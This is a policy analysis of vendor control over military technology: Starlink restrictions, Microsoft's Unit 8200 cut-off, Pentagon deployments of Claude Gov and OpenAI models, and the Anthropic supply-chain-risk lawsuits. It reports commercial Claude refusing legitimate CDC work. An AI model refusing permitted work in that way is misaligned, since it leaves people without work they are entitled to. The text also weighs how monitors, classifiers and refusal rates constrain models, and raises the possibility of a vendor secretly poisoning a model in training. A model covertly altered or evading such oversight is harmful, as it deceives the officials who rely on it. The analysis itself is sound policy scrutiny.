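Russia's army also used Starlink, without permission. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) dates the first reports to 2024, when Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals brought in through third countries under the names of front men. By the end of 2025, Russia was attaching the terminals to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front. Operators could steer these drones by live video, and jamming had little effect on them.

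SpaceX knew where each terminal was but couldn't tell from its location which army was using it, because both armies used the service along the same front. Ukraine's records were poor. By autumn 2025 it had about 200,000 terminals, only half of which had come through official channels, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that half of them were "off the books, from god knows where, in whoever's name" (*Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026). Earlier attempts to register terminals had stalled because soldiers feared that their commanders would take the equipment away.

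The two sides moved quickly once they worked together. Ukrainian News' *Government approves creation of white list of Starlink terminals* dates the news of their cooperation to 29 January 2026, and SpaceX was blocking Russian users by 1 February. The emergency measure was apparently a speed limit that disconnected terminals moving as fast as a drone. Kolomychenko gives the threshold as 90 kilometres an hour. The limit also disrupted some Ukrainian units, and an adviser to the defence minister apologised to them.

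The longer-term measure was a "whitelist", under which SpaceX would disconnect every unregistered terminal in Ukraine. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, told military users to enter their terminals in DELTA, the army's battle management system. Companies applied through a government website, and civilians took their terminals and identity documents to a public office. SpaceX could cut off a terminal but couldn't tell whether the enemy was using it, so the whitelist relied on Ukraine to find out which terminals were its own.

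Accounts of the block's effect differ. The minister's adviser, quoted in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*, described a catastrophe in Russian command and a halt to assaults. In *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, said only that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply lines. Kolomychenko expected slower communication and less efficient units, but no collapse, because Russia still had radio and cable. Russians were also trying to recruit Ukrainians to register terminals for them. The more modest assessments are easier to believe, since the ministry had good reason to advertise a success.

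### The same speed limit, turned on Ukraine

On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones that used Starshield began to lose their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian defence ministry source who said on 15 October that everything was working, so units may have had different experiences. According to Kuragina, the restrictions ended on 24 October. On 12 November, President Zelensky announced that the restrictions had returned along the whole front and in occupied territory.

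A speed limit gives Russian gunners more time to shoot a drone down. An 80-kilometre flight takes half an hour at 160 kilometres an hour and 80 minutes at 60. Recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average. That figure comes from a volunteer-style count of open sources and covers only one day, and hits vary from day to day, but drone crews described the same problem. One commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night.

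Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), a Ukrainian account, says that SpaceX acted at the White House's request and without warning. Reuters' unnamed sources also said the order came from the White House, which was in a dispute with Zelensky at the time. Washington did not officially confirm this. If these accounts are right, SpaceX was carrying out a government's decision, much as Musk had said he would over Crimea.

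Access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, didn't protect Ukraine. The Pentagon had contracted with SpaceX to connect Ukrainian terminals to Starshield, so the Ukrainian army depended on a service but wasn't its customer.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft supplied cloud storage and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit had been storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, since 2022. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

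Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that this review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people had disclosed the least.

After the Guardian report of 6 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. His announcement came seven weeks after the report and about three years after the storage reportedly began.

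By then the unit had apparently moved its data. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reprinted from The Guardian, reports that the unit moved the calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did no operational damage. They had a motive to play down any damage, but a customer with weeks to prepare could probably manage the move. Microsoft stopped supplying the programme, as its terms require, but the programme may have continued.

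It took so long partly because Microsoft also promises its customers privacy. Smith (2025) explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company didn't read the ministry's stored content. Investigators worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and figures for storage use, and Smith credited the newspaper's sources with information the company could not access. The promise is reasonable, since few governments would store secrets with a vendor that searched them for violations, but it means enforcement may depend on a leak.

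Microsoft can see even less when customers run its software on their own servers. In the May statement it acknowledged having no visibility there, or into Israeli government clouds that other companies support. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes several remedies that don't involve reading content:

- closer review of national security contracts before signing;
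- periodic checks on whether a customer's work or circumstances have changed;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The last could help with the fault IHRB identified, provided that employees who know about a misuse are willing to report it.

### How long does a vendor's control last?

A vendor can enforce a safeguard for as long as the vendor runs something the user needs. The US government could enforce selective availability for the same reason, because it ran the GPS satellites. An open-weight model works without its developer, so it is closer to a drone whose owner refuses updates.

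How much the user needs the product matters as much as whether the vendor can switch it off. Unit 8200 could find storage elsewhere, so losing Azure seems to have done it little harm. Ukraine had no full replacement for Starshield, and a change to a speed threshold disrupted its operations overnight. A vendor's restrictions therefore most affect the customers with the fewest alternatives, who aren't necessarily the ones most likely to misuse the product.

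A vendor that can cut off service still has to know when to do it. SpaceX took about three days to act against Russian terminals once it was working with Ukraine, but this was about two years after the first reports of Russian use. SpaceX and Microsoft both acted soon after outsiders supplied the missing information, and neither seems to have found the misuse through its own monitoring.

It is harder to say whether private companies should have this power over military operations. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that a technology company may be the only effective outside check on an abusive programme, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime. But he also questions how well placed companies are to judge such programmes. If Microsoft objects to surveillance on Azure, it isn't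 obvious why it should accept the same agency's use of Word or Windows. He wants companies to publish clear policies in advance.

Microsoft applied a written term, commissioned an inquiry and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted. At Kherson, by contrast, one man gave an order, according to Reuters' sources, and Ukrainian officials who phoned the Pentagon for an explanation got very little. Microsoft's procedure was much fairer, but it was slow enough to give the customer time to leave. A military in the middle of an operation can't accept a decision like the one at Kherson from a supplier, and a 2026 US rule against vendor shut-off addresses that risk.

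Berger warns that frequent cut-offs would lead security agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Ukraine already has reason to avoid them. Kuragina thinks that Ukraine would need years to build an independent satellite network, and that the most realistic alternative is a mixture of communication channels and more autonomous drones. SpaceX's speed limits would not affect a drone that can find its target without a satellite link, but SpaceX would also have no way to stop anyone who captured or copied the drone from using it.

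## Which AI safeguards reach military users today?

The US military buys general-purpose AI from companies that also sell chatbots to the public, but its staff don't always get the same safeguards. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Defense Department chose four vendors in July 2025 for contracts worth up to $200 million each. They were Google (which makes Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). Most of the contract terms are secret. The fullest public account of the safeguards concerns Claude, because Anthropic and the government went to court in 2026 over the company's restrictions on use.

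### Claude and Claude Gov

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a government variant (a version of a commercial model that the vendor has trained or configured for government users). Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared the two in a section on undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most of the details come from Anthropic's declarations, which the government didn't challenge despite having a strong motive to do so.

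| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Keeps some of it; the order doesn't list the differences |
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts; Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't intervene |
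| Usage policy | Prohibits uses for which Anthropic hasn't developed Claude or thinks it isn't ready | Permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

Of Anthropic's three layers, only training can stop a Claude Gov user's request when it arrives. Training is also the hardest to inspect, and its effects may weaken when someone adapts the model. An outsider can't tell from the order which requests Claude Gov still refuses.

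The monitor records signs of misuse but doesn't stop it. Its scores could help an investigator afterwards, but only if somebody reads them, and the order doesn't identify anyone who does. Judge Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't see the Department's prompts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

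Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a main contractor, and after that it can't access, alter or shut down the copy in use. It therefore has much less control than SpaceX has over Starlink or Microsoft has over Azure. The copy stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained model, which protects the military from bad updates as well as from a vendor shutting the model off. Around the time of the July 2025 awards, an update to Grok led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments and, in one case, to call itself "MechaHitler". Neither an update like that nor a repair could reach a fixed copy overnight.

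The Department has resumed some of the testing it gave up in the 1990s. Before it approves a new Claude model, its own staff and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so they are more independent than a Common Criteria evaluation, in which the maker picks and pays the laboratory. But like test flights of Britain's Chinooks, they examine the product only from the outside, and no set of prompts covers everything a user might ask.

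### The refusals at the CDC

The main documented argument for a government variant comes from a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Judge Lin attributes the refusals to the CDC's use of the general model instead of a tailored one. Presumably, people who study dangerous diseases ask questions that closely resemble those of someone who wants to spread them. Military analysts, who may ask about weapons and attacks all day, would run into the same problem more often.

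Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners so the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in the lawsuit, but Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The case is good evidence that safeguards for the public can block legitimate government work, but weaker evidence that governments need separate models. The order omits the number of refusals and the wording of the prompts, and leaves unclear whether the CDC switched to Claude Gov or Anthropic adjusted the version the CDC already had. Creating a separate government model also makes the maker's evidence from civilian use less applicable, as converting an airliner for military use does.

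### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, the day after the company agreed to supply models for classified networks, describes an arrangement in which the vendor keeps more technical control:

- The models run only in the cloud, and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer.
- OpenAI runs a "safety stack" around the models, which includes classifiers that it can update, and has full discretion over it.
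- The Department doesn't get models without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It criticised other, unnamed companies for reducing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of much of Claude Gov. But judging by the published contract terms, Anthropic's restrictions are stronger, because its policy prohibits two uses outright. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its published wording bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so later changes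 wouldn't loosen it.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an extra term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. It published the wording of the surveillance term but only described the promise about the agencies. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the contract contained this promise. Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. OpenAI could still answer him by publishing the clause.

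With contract terms this loose, protection depends mostly on the safety stack. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) thinks the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because a technical block can prevent a use, while contract remedies usually arrive months later. OpenAI said its design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. That claim seems too strong, because a classifier examines requests and answers but can't detect where the data came from or what an officer does with the result. A request to match names against location records might look the same whether the people are foreign agents or American protesters.

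OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need its own copy. But drones have been steered over Starlink, so a weapon with a working satellite link could in principle take instructions from a distant model. A model in the cloud could also pick targets for someone else to strike. Jamming and delays would make remote control by a model unreliable, so the cloud-only restriction is useful, but it isn't a guarantee.

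The published terms also do not settle what happens if a classifier blocks something the law allows. Tillipman asks whether the safety stack or the permission for all lawful purposes would then prevail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that account, the stack depends on the government's tolerance as well as on OpenAI's rights.

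### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (8 September 2026) is based on documents from a freedom of information lawsuit. One of them, labelled P00003, is a version of OpenAI's July 2025 contract with added terms. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems, which it defined as models with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version with the same label.

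OpenAI says that P00003 was a draft from the Department and that the Department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Department spokesman said the phrase appeared in no active contract with OpenAI. The government's handling of the records made these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days afterwards, the lawyer said it wasn't the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no firm date.

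The final contract probably omits the phrase, since both parties specifically deny that it is there and the promised document could expose them if they were lying. But the February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, and the government redacted all of that section's text. OpenAI could have agreed to something similar in other words. The Department's wishes are much clearer, because OpenAI itself says the Department proposed the wording.

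Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". That is one possible reading. Another is that the Department wanted to avoid what happened at the CDC. A refusal rate on its own can't distinguish the two, as an invented example shows. Suppose users send 1,000 requests, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 are for something that both parties have agreed to prohibit:

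| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Prohibited requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 60 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 7.8% |
| Careful variant | 5 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 2.3% |
| Variant without the restriction | 5 of 980 | 0 of 20 | 0.5% |

The careful variant fixes nearly all the wrongful refusals and still enforces the agreement, but a contract that required the lowest overall refusal rate would favour the variant without the restriction. A better contract would set a separate target for each column. The parties would first have to agree on which requests belong in each, and this may be their main disagreement.

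### Google, xAI and the GenAI.mil portal

Most of the Department's staff who use these models do so through GenAI.mil, an internal portal that opened in December 2025. The senior official James Mazol recalled that about 80,000 people in the Department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) reports a higher figure from the same month. Mazol's figure of 1.7 million was probably out of date, since CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) had already given it in August.

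Gemini was the first commercial model on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal. ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, while the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions kept Claude off (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The three models on the portal are cleared for impact level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns how well a cloud service protects information, so a cleared model could still refuse reasonable requests, accept harmful ones, or make things up.

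Much less is public about which requests these models refuse on the portal. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised "safety-forward AI" in February, but the detailed description of a safety stack came with the separate agreement for classified networks. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT for "all lawful uses", and interprets this to mean that OpenAI couldn't add restrictions for moral or technical reasons. If so, ChatGPT Mil may have fewer safeguards than OpenAI's classified service, even though staff mostly use it for paperwork.

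The July 2025 contracts are the main evidence for Google and xAI (The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts and later amendments). All four vendors agreed to forecast the risks of future models and to join the Department in tabletop exercises, and Google agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI". This work may help officials use the models sensibly, but it doesn't show which safeguards the models have. OpenAI's February contract for classified networks has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but that isn't good evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government hadn't yet released their contracts for classified networks.

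The Department extended this kind of access in May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Department had given Congress almost no detail about the terms (Warren, 2026). She asked which safeguards each company had agreed to and how the Department tests one vendor's model against another's. One company has said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. It is hard to say how much that adds to the Department's own rules without knowing what those situations are.

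Joshua Marcuse, who directs defence strategy at Google's public sector business, argues in the CNAS essay that separate government versions may disappear. On 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and to the Department on the same day. Marcuse expects such releases to become normal and suggests that vendors reconsider splitting their products between commercial and government customers. He has a commercial interest in this, but it would spare military users from being left with an old model whose faults the vendor had already fixed for everyone else. The drawback is that a model that reaches the military on its first day has no record of civilian use, so any testing has to happen before release or while staff are already using it.

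The portal has also changed who acts as the integrator. By April 2026, staff had used it to build about 100,000 agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a series of steps. The person who sets up an agent makes choices that an engineer would make for a warship or an aircraft. This matters little for an agent that fills in travel forms, but the Department plans to put the same kinds of models on its secret and top-secret networks.

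### Claude inside Palantir's Maven

Some military users access a model through another company's product. Palantir, a data analysis company, sells the Department the Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Tillipman explains that Claude reached classified networks through Maven and cites a Washington Post report that it was generating proposed targets during the US campaign in Iran. Maven's designers could present a target as a lead to check or as an item ready for approval without any change to Claude's training.

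An integrator also complicates the contract. Judge Lin notes that the Department's platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's terms with a partner may differ from the partner's terms with the Department, and Tillipman warns that even terms a developer negotiates directly with the government may settle only part of what users in the field do with a model. An officer who has read neither contract could easily use the model in a way that one allows and the other prohibits.

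The integrator may be the only company in a position to notice misuse, but it has little reason to report its customer. A developer that can't see prompts has few ways to find out whether customers are following its policy other than asking the integrator, and asking can be risky. One of the Department's complaints in the 2026 dispute was that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. It is undisputed that Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

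### Open-weight models

Because the weights of an open-weight model are public, its developer has no ongoing control over it. The model comes with a licence and whatever alignment training the developer gave it. Classifiers protect the user only if the user or an integrator chooses to run them. A military with the necessary engineers can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

The Department's use of open-weight models is poorly documented. Fortune (2024) looked at defence work by AI companies, including Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, and found mostly small projects and tests. The clearest recent sign of interest is the May 2026 agreement with Reflection, a start-up that DW describes as making powerful open-source AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024 and that it hadn't announced a commercial product.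 Warren asked why the Department had chosen a company that, as of July, hadn't publicly released any model. The agreement is therefore better evidence of what the Department hoped to use than of what its staff were using.

Open-weight models appeal to the Department because no supplier can shut one down in the middle of an operation, and because the Department can run as many tests as it likes on the exact copy it will use. The weights are less helpful than the Chinook's source code would have been, because an engineer can read code to see what each part is for, while researchers can only partly interpret weights.

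In daily use, Claude Gov is closer to an open-weight model than to ChatGPT in OpenAI's cloud, because Anthropic can't monitor or stop the copy it has delivered. But when the Department wants a better model, Anthropic can refuse to supply the next version or ask for new terms first. A developer that has published a model's weights can't later withhold that model or change its terms, so it has to include any restriction it cares about in the training or the licence from the start.

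## Can the government make an AI vendor give up its restrictions?

A vendor that trains new versions of a model can renegotiate its terms before it supplies each one. In 2026 the Department tried to settle the terms permanently by insisting on the right to use any model it bought for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government excluded it from defence systems and tried to cut off much of its other business. Two courts reviewed these measures under different laws and reached opposite results. By mid-November the government had shown it could shut out a vendor for keeping its restrictions, but it had not made Anthropic drop them.

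### The clause and the two limits Anthropic kept

Federal agencies normally take commercial software under the same licence as other customers, unless they negotiate different terms. Secretary Pete Hegseth changed that default for AI in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. He told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services the Department buys, according to Judge Rita Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under such a provision, a vendor's usage policy no longer limits what the military may do with a model. The memorandum described this as replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

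In autumn 2025, during discussions about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

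Amodei's reasons were partly about reliability. Anthropic's training and testing suggested that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that giving up the limits would contradict the company's founding values. Better test results could resolve the concern about reliability but not the one about surveillance law, because a more capable model would make surveillance easier.

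According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Department could call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael's later memo described the offer as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Michael still had good reason to dislike the offer. An exception by phone is more flexible than a flat ban, but it would require a company executive to make a decision about an operation at short notice, as Elon Musk did over Crimea.

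Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Hegseth chose the designation, which did not force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions, as the Act would have.

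Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

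### Two laws and two courts

The Department invoked two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or command. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives him a similar power. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 Act to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

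The courts disagreed from the start. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Department gets vital AI during a war.

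The table compares the final rulings, which came a month apart. Its account of the D.C. Circuit's opinion comes from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
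| Anthropic's control over Claude | It has no access to deployed copies | It shapes each new version through training |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | The government owed it and didn't give it | The government could give notice afterwards because it had to act quickly |
| Result | Judgment against the designation and the wider bans | The exclusion stays in place |

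### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

By August the government had dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Michael had made this claim in his memo and his first statement to the court. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't reach a copy of Claude after delivering it, and the government didn't rebut this. Michael didn't repeat the claim in his next statement, a week after his first. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had "poisoned" in training. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

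The remaining question was whether the Department could trust Anthropic. Judge Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert acts such as inserting malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is quite different. She also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael had kept negotiating after calling the company hostile, and in April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

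The Department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth told congressional committees that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he didn't discuss any. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

In response to the claim of retaliation, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Judge Lin was not persuaded. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance, and nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. That timing is slightly weaker evidence of retaliation because the January memorandum had just made such restrictions contrary to Department policy. The government's own words are stronger evidence.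 Hegseth complained in his announcement of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press".

The ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had the weakest legal basis. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other work related to the Department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

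Anthropic won on some points, but Judge Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Department could choose whichever vendor it liked.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. As Bot Mutiny reports it, the argument about the 2018 Act has four steps:

1. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation and so deny its function to the government.
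2. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves when it trains each version, and this can count as manipulation.
3. Anthropic may well have "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
4. It doesn't matter that Anthropic has no kill switch, because the Department needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, which it regarded as narrower. The courts therefore don't contradict each other on what the statutes mean, but they disagree about why the government acted. The majority found that Anthropic's speech on AI safety had not caused the exclusion.

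Judge Lin and the majority also see the next version of Claude differently. Judge Lin relied on the fact that the Department tests each new model and decides whether to use it. The Department's testers would quickly notice a model that openly refused a common kind of request, but they might miss a behaviour that the vendor wanted to hide. If the Department rejected the new version, it would be left with an ageing model. The majority was right that training gives a vendor continuing power over a customer, even one that holds its own copy of the model.

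But every company that trains models has this power, including those that accept the "any lawful use" clause. Judge Lin pointed out that, on the government's theory, signing the clause would not have removed the risk, because Anthropic could still have altered a model secretly. The government's best reply is that a company with strong moral objections has more reason to alter one. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the record identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested that the incident reflected a misunderstanding. The question is some evidence that Anthropic cared how the military used Claude, but weak evidence that it would sabotage a model. A vendor planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the clause and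 keep quiet.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to companies that are on good terms with the Department. OpenAI controls its classifiers, which gives it a more direct way to block a function than Anthropic has after it delivers Claude Gov. The ruling lets the Secretary exclude a vendor on such grounds but doesn't require him to, so the outcome depends largely on which vendors he trusts.

### The dissent and the request for rehearing

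Judge Karen Henderson, the third member of the panel, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the Act uses it alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, it excludes "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

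The majority's reading has a practical advantage because the Department may never be able to prove what a supplier secretly intends. But it has no obvious limit, since every software maker shapes what its product will and won't do, and most products deny some function a customer might want. Under Henderson's reading, the Department could still stop buying from a vendor whose terms it disliked, but it couldn't use this Act to treat the disagreement as a security threat.

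On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government's appeal of Judge Lin's March injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

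### What the June memorandum requires of vendors

While the courts were considering Anthropic's past conduct, the President set rules for all vendors. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, applies to the Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Officials must use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval.

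Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for example for testing or an urgent operation, but must report it in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

The rule addresses a real danger, such as the reported Starlink cut-off at Kherson. It is also broader than the "any lawful use" clause because it covers what a vendor can do as well as what its contract permits.

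Claude Gov already meets much of this standard. OpenAI's service meets less of it, because OpenAI controls classifiers that can block a request. The government might approve the classifiers in advance, but the memorandum doesn't make clear whether approval would let a vendor keep the power to prevent use, or only the power to modify the system. A very strict reading of the rule might even forbid a model that a vendor has trained to refuse some requests. Officials probably didn't intend this, since they also want systems to act within the law.

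The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. Developers do most of that shaping through training, so a vendor that makes its model steerable uses the same power that the D.C. Circuit majority treated as a supply chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes "steerable" to mean steerable to a commander's intent, but the memorandum doesn't specify who should do the steering.

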